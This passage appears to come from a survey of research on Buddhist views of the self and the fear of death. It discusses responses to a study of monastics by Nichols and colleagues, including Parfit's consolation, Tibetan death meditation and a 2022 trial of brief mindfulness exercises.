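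Among later works, *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* contrasts the monastics' answers with Parfit's report that his view consoled him, and points out that whether the view comforts people is an empirical question. *Death and Happiness*, a study of how Tibetan Buddhists meditate on dying, describes people who fear death and use that fear to strengthen their practice. On that account, fear isn't necessarily a sign that the teaching has failed.

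None of the monastics whom Nichols and colleagues questioned had meditated for many years. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a learned belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an instinctive one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial on mindfulness and the fear of death, but the trial studied brief exercises, so it can't show what years of meditation would do.
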